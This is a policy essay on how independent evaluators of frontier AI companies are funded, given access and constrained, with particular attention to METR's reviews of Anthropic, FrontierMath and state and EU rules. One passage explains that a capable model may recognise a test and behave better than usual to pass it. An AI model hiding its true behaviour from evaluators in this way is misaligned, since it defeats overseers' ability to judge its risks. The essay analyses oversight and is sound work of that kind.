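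Brundage and colleagues would go further than AEF-1. They want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. During a cooling-off period, someone who has left one job may not take another, or may not do certain work in it. A former developer couldn't immediately audit old colleagues, and an auditor couldn't go straight to a job at the company being audited.

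The two directions have different drawbacks. Barnes wrote that to keep up with increasingly complex safety arguments, METR needs people who might otherwise work at frontier companies. If METR had to wait two years before using a new recruit, much of what that person knew would be out of date. METR could reduce this problem by assigning a former Anthropic employee to OpenAI's models, but that would raise suspicion of a different conflict of interest.

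Barring auditors from joining the companies they audit guards against the hope of a job there, which is the more worrying temptation, but it makes auditing a less attractive career. Wall Street's star analysts left for hedge funds after the reforms cut their pay. A young researcher who knew that two years at an evaluator would delay a job at OpenAI or Anthropic might decide not to work for the evaluator. The independent monitors in the settlement accepted a three-year ban after their work ended, but they had established firms to return to.

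Brundage and his colleagues also propose a nonprofit to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Among the rules proposed for AI, this comes closest to Gujarat's repeat measurements, because it could expose poor work even when the auditor had disclosed every conflict of interest. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that the nonprofit would oversee, including METR, Apollo and Transluce.

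### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Disclosure seems the least demanding of these rules, but a mathematics test shows how it can go wrong. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by professional mathematicians. Epoch kept almost all of the problems secret so that AI companies couldn't train their models on them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with at most about 2% for earlier models.

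Epoch updated its paper that day to thank OpenAI for supporting the project. Some of the mathematicians had written problems without knowing that OpenAI was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, later explained that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

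The line of thanks also left out the most important fact, that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch explained this in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025), adding that OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was holding back. According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on this material.

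OpenAI had the answers, which was a bigger worry than the possibility that its funding might lead Epoch to make the problems too easy. A register of payments wouldn't have revealed that OpenAI had the answers. To judge the result, readers needed to know who owned the problems, who could see them and what the contract forbade Epoch to say. The mathematicians needed to know this before they agreed to take part.

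FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, not safety, and OpenAI funded a difficult test that might not otherwise have existed. There is also no good evidence that OpenAI misused its access. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. But Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of problems, and the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December.

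The 50 withheld problems are a better check than any promise. If a model had learned the other answers in training, it should do much worse on problems that OpenAI had never seen. The check is rough, because a model that can solve 25% of such problems should solve about 12 or 13 of the 50, and luck could easily move that by three in either direction. It would expose a model that had memorised most of the answers, but probably not one that had gained a few points from seeing them.

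## How AI companies' control of access affects outside evaluators

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it relies on them for unreleased models and internal records, and sometimes for permission to publish what it learns. This access dependence can affect an outside evaluator regardless of who funds its work.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, covered the risk that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, would intentionally cause harm inside the companies that built them. Customers never see these agents at work, so METR needed the companies' help at almost every step.

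METR could not require any company to take part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to, and each could withdraw without METR announcing it. If a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR found and left, the published report would have looked the same as if it had never taken part. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a reader can't rule it out.

Confidentiality rules limit what METR's staff can say publicly. METR sorts what it knows into six levels of secrecy and refers to each unreleased model by a codename, such as "playful-panda". Outside official publications, staff may not use non-public information to comment on a company. They may say that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but not that no company has a model able to do a certain task. METR also warns them not to confirm that they lack access to something, because that reveals information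 too. These rules make companies more willing to share secrets, but they also mean that a METR researcher who learns something worrying can normally tell the public only through a formal report, after any review the company has negotiated.

The companies then decided what to show METR. They let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and they told it how they used AI internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's agents. METR also gathered some evidence itself, including a survey of 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers. But an evaluator can't ask for a document it doesn't know exists, so a company that wanted to hide something would have had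 the advantage.

METR wrote a private report for each company before the public one. According to METR's own posts, reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. METR could therefore publish a conclusion that a company disliked, but the company could withhold the non-public evidence for it, and readers would then have to take METR's word.

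METR acknowledged in the report that it needed good working relations with the four companies, and that this had affected the design of the exercise and some of its judgement calls. The companies didn't have to ask for favours, because METR knew it would need their cooperation again. An evaluator can therefore feel pressure from a company that doesn't pay it.

METR considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments of each model on its release. Regular assessments would show dangers that arise before release, but they may also increase the pressure on METR, because it would need the companies to invite it back every time.

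### Nine weeks with one Risk Report

METR's dealings with Anthropic show how a single review works. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the relevant tests that they could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its own staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

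According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic sent a small METR team a non-public supplement on 6 March. It contained the survey questions, an internal review and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. METR and Anthropic discussed this material in a shared chat channel. METR also had Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review. For that review, METR had received the unredacted version of a report on possible sabotage by the same model (METR, 2026).

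METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and its final text on 27 April. It published on 8 May, nine weeks after it started, and the model was on sale throughout.

Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information and to veto the whole review, but did neither. Even an unused veto can influence a review, since an evaluator may soften a draft to make sure it is published. One of the terms reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review followed. A company that withdrew from the Frontier Risk Report would not have attracted such attention.

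METR's review was critical of the survey of Anthropic staff. It pointed out that the lowest probability they could choose was "<50% chance". An employee who thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher would have given the same answer as one who thought there was almost none. Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

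Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR concluded that Anthropic's statement about the survey was inaccurate. METR found this error only because Anthropic answered its questions candidly, since the published report did not reveal it. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it couldn't check for itself whether the employees had felt pressure to change their answers, though it had no reason to think the pressure was strong.

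METR published two versions of the review. The updated version left out two criticisms that METR expected Anthropic to address by revising the Risk Report. METR (2026) recommended the original, which preserved a record of what Anthropic had first written. If METR had published only the updated version, readers would not have known how much Anthropic had needed to correct.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests and the model's months of public use rather than on Anthropic's argument. During those months, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of science. With only the evidence in the Risk Report, METR would probably have disagreed. An unreleased model has no such public record, so an evaluator depends much more on what the company chooses to share.

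### What withheld evidence did to METR's judgement

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its next Risk Report, published in August 2026, according to a blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had less access than in the spring because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could again veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

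Jurkovic and his colleagues tentatively accepted the rating, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic included in the internal version but left out of the public one led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

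Readers of the public report therefore had reason to trust the monitoring more than METR did. However, withheld evidence doesn't always count against a company. In the spring review, the information Anthropic shared privately had made METR less worried about automated research. An outsider who knows only that a company is withholding something can't tell whether it is reassuring or worrying.

In a third case, the two versions differed mostly in wording. In its public August report, Anthropic described the speed-up AI gave its research as considerable but still less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's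 indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Many readers would have taken the public wording to mean well below two, although it was not false.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

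These reviews are good evidence that METR will criticise a company it depends on. Anthropic also responded to the harsh spring review by giving METR more access. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating each time. It may have been right to do so, because outsiders could see some of the models' limits. A harder test would be for METR to conclude that a risk is high when the company has called it low, which no published review of Anthropic has yet done.

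### More access, more redactions

The November review was part of a larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI helps build better AI, models could become dangerous before anyone has prepared safeguards. A METR team studied this for 11 weeks from August to October. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that the team examined staff surveys and data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

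METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis. At those rates, progress that used to take a year would take between just over four months and about 11 months.

Readers can't easily tell where in that range the truth lies. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different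 figure.

In the October review, METR saw one document and Anthropic redacted nothing. METR had access to much more in November, but the public could check much less of what mattered. The deeper access probably improved METR's judgement. It also made readers rely more on METR's competence and independence, because they could no longer follow the argument themselves.

Liam Byrne, chair of a British House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. The company refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote for the company that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

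In a reply of the same date, also headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Trade secrecy is a good reason not to publish a document but a weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that promises not to publish it. Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks, since every extra reader adds some risk. But if the company alone decides who can be trusted with the document, no outsider except METR itself can check METR's conclusions.

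### Why evaluators want deeper access

Apollo Research argues that evaluators now need deeper access to models. Results from ordinary tests are becoming harder to interpret, because a capable model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to tidy a company's files and leaves a password among them to see whether the model will misuse it. If the model leaves the password alone, an evaluator who sees only this result will record good behaviour. One who can read the chain of thought may find that the model treated the task as a possible test. If the chain of thought doesn't mention a test, the evaluator might still want to know whether the developer trained the model on similar tests, or to check the model's internal activity for signs that it detected one. Records of the model's behaviour in real work would be better still, because those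 situations were less likely to look staged.

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR put little weight on artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour and used real incidents, some of which the companies had reported to it privately. Real incidents are probably better evidence than staged tests, but using them gives the company more control over what the evaluator sees. An evaluator can write its own test, whereas only the company knows how many incidents it had and which ones it didn't report.

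Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts much of the case for deeper access. The company wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It also argues for keeping some information secret, either because it could help malicious people or because, like details of computing power and training, it is commercially sensitive.

The security concern is the easier one to address. METR lets only the researchers working on an evaluation see an unreleased model's answers, and it makes a secret copy of its software for each evaluation. Evaluators can also work on the company's own computers, so nothing has to leave its systems. The concern about trade secrets is harder to address because the information a rival would most want, such as how a company trains its models and how quickly they improve, is often the most important for judging risk.

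### Better terms

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team of six METR researchers what it calls employee-like access. *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. The researchers can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic gave up its veto and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

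| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | What the company could block |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February section on automated R&D, published in May | A non-public supplement and answers to questions | The whole review, or sensitive details |
| Frontier Risk Report, published in May | Internal models and information at four companies | Its non-public evidence |
| Review of Anthropic's August section on misalignment, published in October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | The whole review, or any part of it |
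| Assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, published in November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Any non-public information |
| Employee-like access, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Information in narrow categories set beforehand |

The right to publish is the largest improvement. METR had wanted it since at least the spring, when it hoped companies would be allowed only to redact its reports. A company with no veto can't suppress a damning report, but it can make another one less likely by not inviting the evaluator back.

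Disclosing redactions discourages a company from hiding evidence merely because it is embarrassing, particularly if the evaluator can call a redaction unjustified. But readers still can't see the redacted evidence. The November assessment disclosed its redactions carefully, yet readers couldn't choose between 1.1 and 2.9.

Fixed access terms would protect an evaluator while they last. If a company promises two years of access to every frontier model before release, an evaluator that publishes a harsh report after three months still has 21 months of access left. The protection weakens towards the end, when the evaluator starts to think about renewal. It also depends on how binding the agreement is, and Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic compares the new arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but banks can't remove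 those examiners.

A smaller problem is that METR's team uses Anthropic's laptops, offices and software, even though Anthropic holds that evaluators should not be operationally dependent on the company they assess. If relations broke down, the team could lose these tools along with its access.

Several evaluators could examine the same model. If two evaluators work independently and each has a 60% chance of finding a serious flaw, there is an 84% chance that at least one will find it. The company would then gain less by excluding a critic, and a lenient evaluator would be easier to spot next to a stricter one. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others. But these benefits depend on the evaluators studying the same danger. If one covers biology and another misalignment, dropping either leaves its subject uncovered.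 The company also chooses all of the evaluators, so it could gradually replace the strict ones.

An audit card would make such changes easier to see. It is a standard statement attached to an assessment that lists who did the work, what access they had, which methods they used and what the company could change before publication. METR's reviews already begin with much of this information. A system card may describe a three-day test of a finished model and an 11-week investigation inside a company in similar words, and a common format would let readers compare the two.

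An audit card, though, describes only the evaluators to whom the company gave access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. White wrote in December of continuing work with the UK's AI Security Institute, so the refusal was not a complete break. But people learned of the refusal from the press. A card could list evaluators who had assessed the company's previous model but not this one, with the company's reason and the evaluator's reply. Evaluators would first have to be free to confirm that they had lost access, and METR's present confidentiality rules discourage such confirmation.

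Under all of these remedies, a company can still decline to invite a critic back. Fixed terms delay that decision, having several evaluators makes it less useful to the company, and a fuller audit card would make it more embarrassing. To take the decision away from the company, someone else would have to choose the evaluator and be able to make the company grant access. A pooled fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose could choose the evaluator, but it would need a contract or a law to compel access.

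## Assessments required by law or done by governments

California and New York regulate frontier AI, but neither requires companies to submit their models to an outside assessor. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, though these audits will cover a company's compliance, not its models. The European Union's code of practice calls for outside testing, but companies can decline to sign it. Government institutes in Britain and the US also test new models, with the developers' consent.

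### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the report must give the results of the company's risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators were involved, but the company does not have to use any.

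New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same rule. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that lawmakers dropped a requirement for yearly independent audits from an earlier version. A California State Assembly analysis from July 2025 describes a draft of SB 53 that would also have required audits, starting in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes, the sponsor of New York's amended act, introduced a bill to add outside checks of compliance. It went to committee, according to the bill tracker Smith Moses.

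Without audits, a state may not find out that a company has ignored its own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement in California will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. New York at least charges large developers for the costs of its oversight office, according to BillTrack50, so a company can't cut the office's budget by taking its business elsewhere.

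Illinois went further in July 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before to hire an outside auditor every year. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire would probably stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, though not from auditing OpenAI. It's less clear whether the rule covers an auditor that also earns consulting fees from the company. The auditor must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest, but the audit rules don't require those staff to step aside.

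Auditors get all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may make them read it on its premises and restrict their notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. It can remove trade secrets and information that could harm security, as long as it describes what it removed and why. Officials who ask for the report are also entitled only to a redacted version, whereas the bank monitors' reports went to the regulators.

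According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million about every 80 minutes.

### How a company could pass its audit without outside tests

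Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a new model in 2028. The Illinois law requires the company to describe in its framework how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't require it to use them for every model. The company therefore writes that it will hire outside evaluators whenever its own tests show that a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon.

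The company's staff run those tests and give the model one attempt at each task. It scores just below the threshold. It might have reached the threshold with ten attempts, but the staff don't test this. The company releases the model with a report that describes the tests and states that no outsiders took part.

A company can pass an audit even if no outsider has assessed whether its model is dangerous. An auditor who reviews the company some months later can conclude that it has substantially complied if its framework covers every subject the law lists, its staff ran the tests the framework promised, and it published its report on time.

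A determined auditor could go further, because the law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Staff who sincerely believed that one attempt was enough would have a fairly strong defence, unless testing practice had advanced so far that the belief was no longer reasonable.

### The European code

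The EU's AI Act has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models, those that could cause large-scale harm. Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The developers may do all of these evaluations themselves.

The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it also agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. The code is formally voluntary, but the European Commission plans to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow it, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which refused that month, must show another way that they comply with the Act.

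The code has two exceptions that let a signatory rely on its own tests. One covers a model at least about as safe as another that has already been fully assessed. Suppose outside evaluators test a company's model in March and find the risk acceptable. In June the company finishes a successor that scores no higher on a few quick tests of dangerous knowledge. If the company knows of no other difference that would raise the risk, it can release the successor without bringing the evaluators back. This saves outsiders from repeating work on minor updates, but the company decides what counts as minor, and quick tests may miss a new ability.

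The other exception is for a company that looks for a qualified evaluator in good time and can't find one. The code's example of a proper search is a public call lasting 20 business days. The field is so small that an honest search could fail, but a company could also make its search fail by offering terms that few evaluators would accept. Either way, it has to justify itself to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

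The AI Office's own powers are a stronger check. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, 200 times the Illinois maximum. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to test every model, so most assessments will still come from developers and the evaluators they hire.

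| | California and New York | Illinois, from 2028 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is outside assessment compulsory? | No | Yes, a yearly audit of compliance | For signatories, with two exceptions |
| Who chooses and pays? | The company, if it uses anyone | The company | The company |
| What counts as independent? | No test | No financial interest either way; no pay tied to results | Evaluators must be independent and qualified |
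| What access must the company give? | None | Materials the auditor reasonably needs | Enough to test the model |
| Who sees the result? | The public, in summary | The public and the state, with redactions | The AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | California: $1 million. New York: $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, under the AI Act |

### Governments as assessors

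Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

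Under the agreements, developers may give CAISI versions of a model with some or all safeguards removed. A tester who asks an ordinary version how to make a pathogen more dangerous will probably get a refusal, which doesn't show whether the model is capable of answering. Testing a version without safeguards shows what a criminal could get from the model by bypassing the safeguards.

Governments fund both institutes, so neither needs a developer's fees. An institute that publishes a harsh finding doesn't lose a client, and a developer can't replace the institute with a more lenient one that has the same official standing.

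The developer can still refuse access, as Anthropic did to a British institute in September 2026. The US agreements are also voluntary. A company has the most reason to refuse when it expects a bad result, so governments may not get to test the models they most need to test.

Political pressure partly replaces commercial pressure. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to match directives from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the White House's AI plan. In 2025 the American and British governments both removed "safety" from their institutes' names. On the day Britain renamed its institute, it announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Nobody has shown that these changes altered a finding. But a minister who wants AI companies to invest has a reason to prefer reassuring results, and a government in a dispute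 with a developer might want alarming ones.

In early June 2026 President Trump ordered US intelligence agencies to take part in testing new models for risks, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The agencies know a lot about cyberattacks and weapons, but they may also want to use the abilities they are testing for. An agency that found a model unusually good at breaking into foreign computers might see it as an asset as well as a danger, and readers of its assessment would have no way to know which view had shaped it.

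Governments find it harder than companies to hire and keep staff because governments pay less. Skilled people also move between employers in this small field. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues on how to carry out SB 53, lists 18 writers and advisers. By publication, one of them had moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and a third to the California office that receives companies' reports under the law. None of these moves is improper, and they spread expertise, but they mean that a publicly paid assessor may still be judging a future employer.

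### The White House accord and licensed verifiers

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments over new laws. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, a company team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that hears from all three.

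The accord covers more than the state laws do, because the outside auditor has to judge whether the controls work and the committee has to make sure the company fixes any problems. But the accord creates no legal duty, so a company that hired a weak auditor, or none, would face embarrassment but no fine. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

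Under a licensing system, a public agency would set standards for the private verifiers that assess AI companies, license those that met the standards, and withdraw the licence of any that did poor work. This could provide more testers than a government could hire, and the verifiers could pay them market rates.

Licensing verifiers is a weaker safeguard if companies can choose among them. Suppose four licensed verifiers all meet the standard but judge borderline cases differently, so that their chances of approving a particular model are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If the agency assigned one at random, the model would have a 50% chance of approval. If the developer knew the verifiers' records and chose the most lenient, the chance would be 80%.

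In addition to licensing verifiers, the agency could narrow the gap by repeating some assessments and withdrawing licences from verifiers who missed serious problems. It could also assign verifiers itself, as the researchers assigned auditors to factories in Gujarat.

A licence also gives politicians a way to punish a verifier. An administration that disliked alarming findings could tighten the standards until the most critical verifier failed them. Neither the agency nor the verifiers could count as independent of the government unless the agency could withdraw a licence only on fixed grounds and verifiers had a right of appeal.

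### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's position on who should choose the assessor changed during 2026. In June, the company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that developers themselves engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined legislation that would give the government a much larger role.

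*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes a proposal that would require companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to report serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for risks involving biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release, internal use or further training, following a set procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Companies would also have to give evaluators inside their offices "roughly employee-like access".

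The other two principles would limit how fast AI improves across the industry and how soon a much stronger model may help build the next one.

Testing a model before the company uses it internally would give the assessor a chance to influence whether the company does so. METR's spring review of Anthropic's Risk Report came out after the model went on sale.

Compulsory access would also stop a company from keeping out every critic, but a company that could pick its own embedded evaluators could still meet the legal duty by choosing the friendliest qualified team. A bill based on Amodei's outline would have to specify who selects these evaluators, how long they stay and who can remove them.

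### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the rules would impose fixed costs, which big AI companies could absorb. He thinks the rules could not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use.

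If testing a model cost $5 million, it would take 0.025% of annual revenue at a company with $20 billion, 1% at a company with $500 million, and 50% at a start-up with $10 million. A rule that covered all three would badly hurt the start-up and barely affect the largest company, as Sacks fears.

But a law doesn't have to cover all three. Illinois requires audits only of companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Its definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used for the original training, so a start-up that adapted a very large downloaded model might have to publish a report on it, but still wouldn't need an auditor. Amodei's testing rules are also for frontier models, and most of the small custom models Sacks mentions would fall outside a sensible definition of "frontier".

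Exempting small models also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about these models, particularly those that anyone can download and alter. The further a law goes to meet Sacks's objection, the more small models go without an outside assessment.

Capture can also happen without high costs. Dave Karpf, responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, asked whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). A company in the lead loses less from a slowdown than a rival trying to catch up does. It may also have the most influence over how regulators define a dangerous ability or an adequate test, because its staff know the most.

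Amodei has a conflict of interest, but this doesn't make the plan wrong. The power to block a release would also apply to Anthropic's models, and a company that only wanted to burden its competitors could have asked for something much less restrictive for itself. The details of the final rules will be better evidence of capture than the outline. If they required tests that Anthropic already ran and left out the ones it found awkward, Sacks's charge would look much stronger.

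The plan may not become law soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to regulate AI. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto anything they passed.

### Which tests should a public body do?

OpenAI's plan for federal law, published in June 2026, would strengthen CAISI and make it the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models. There is a good case for this when the tests are dangerous. To find out whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon, testers need to know which of its answers are correct, and much of that knowledge is classified. Sharing a model without safeguards is also risky, because each additional private firm that handles it is another possible source of a leak.

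Government testers could also see more trade secrets. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's study of the company's research because rivals could use it. A government institute has no AI products to sell and can put its staff under legal duties of secrecy, so a company has less reason to withhold information from it.

The public, however, might learn even less from a secret government test than it did from METR's redacted report. Readers would have to trust officials who couldn't show their evidence and whose political superiors might have wanted a particular answer. Private evaluators could therefore be better for work that doesn't need classified knowledge, such as checking whether a company's monitoring catches a misbehaving model. They could publish more of their reasoning, and a second team could repeat the work.

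Either kind of tester would also take time to build up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's plan for listing obligations without saying which steps must come first. If a law required government tests before CAISI had the staff to run them, companies would either wait in a queue or get waivers and go back to assessing themselves.

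### Who can appoint and dismiss the assessor

Most of these laws and proposals restrict an assessor's financial ties but leave the choice of assessor to the company.

| Law or proposal | Who appoints the assessor | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | The company, if it wants one | The company |
| Illinois audit | The company | The company, by hiring another auditor |
| EU code of practice | The company | The company |
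| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission | The Commission |
| British and US institutes | The government | The government; the company can refuse access |
| White House accord | The company | The company |
| Testing under Amodei's plan | The government, directly or by licensing | The government, directly or by withdrawing a licence |

Of the laws passed so far, only the AI Act lets a public body both choose who assesses a model and demand access for those assessors. The British and US institutes can choose who assesses a model but cannot demand access. Illinois gives auditors a right to documents but lets the company choose the auditors.

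Under the 2003 settlement, each bank hired its own monitor but needed the regulators' approval to appoint one and the SEC's written consent to dismiss one. Illinois could add similar terms to its law without paying for the audits itself. Under the current law, if an auditor finds serious failings at a company in 2028, that company still decides whether to hire it again in 2029.

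## Whether the settlement's lessons carry over to AI

Illinois could copy the settlement's rules on appointing and dismissing monitors, and AI companies could copy its rules on pay and reporting lines. The argument that this would make safety assessments less biased has four premises:

1. Affiliation bias fell at the sanctioned banks.
2. Structural separation was one cause of the fall.
3. Commercial pressure reaches AI safety assessors through the same channels as it reached analysts.
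4. Closing those channels would not cost assessors the knowledge they need.

### Did the bias fall or move?

Some of the affiliation bias that disappeared from the sanctioned banks' ratings may have moved elsewhere, for instance to analysts' top picks, where banking clients were over-represented.

Analysts may also flatter a company they would like to work for. Serafeim and Wu (2017) studied analysts who forecast the earnings of banks, some of which might later hire them. The analysts' first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic for a possible future employer, and their last was relatively pessimistic. A low final forecast makes it easy for a bank to beat expectations. They showed no such pattern for banks unlikely to hire them. The pattern grew stronger after the settlement, and the more biased analysts were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

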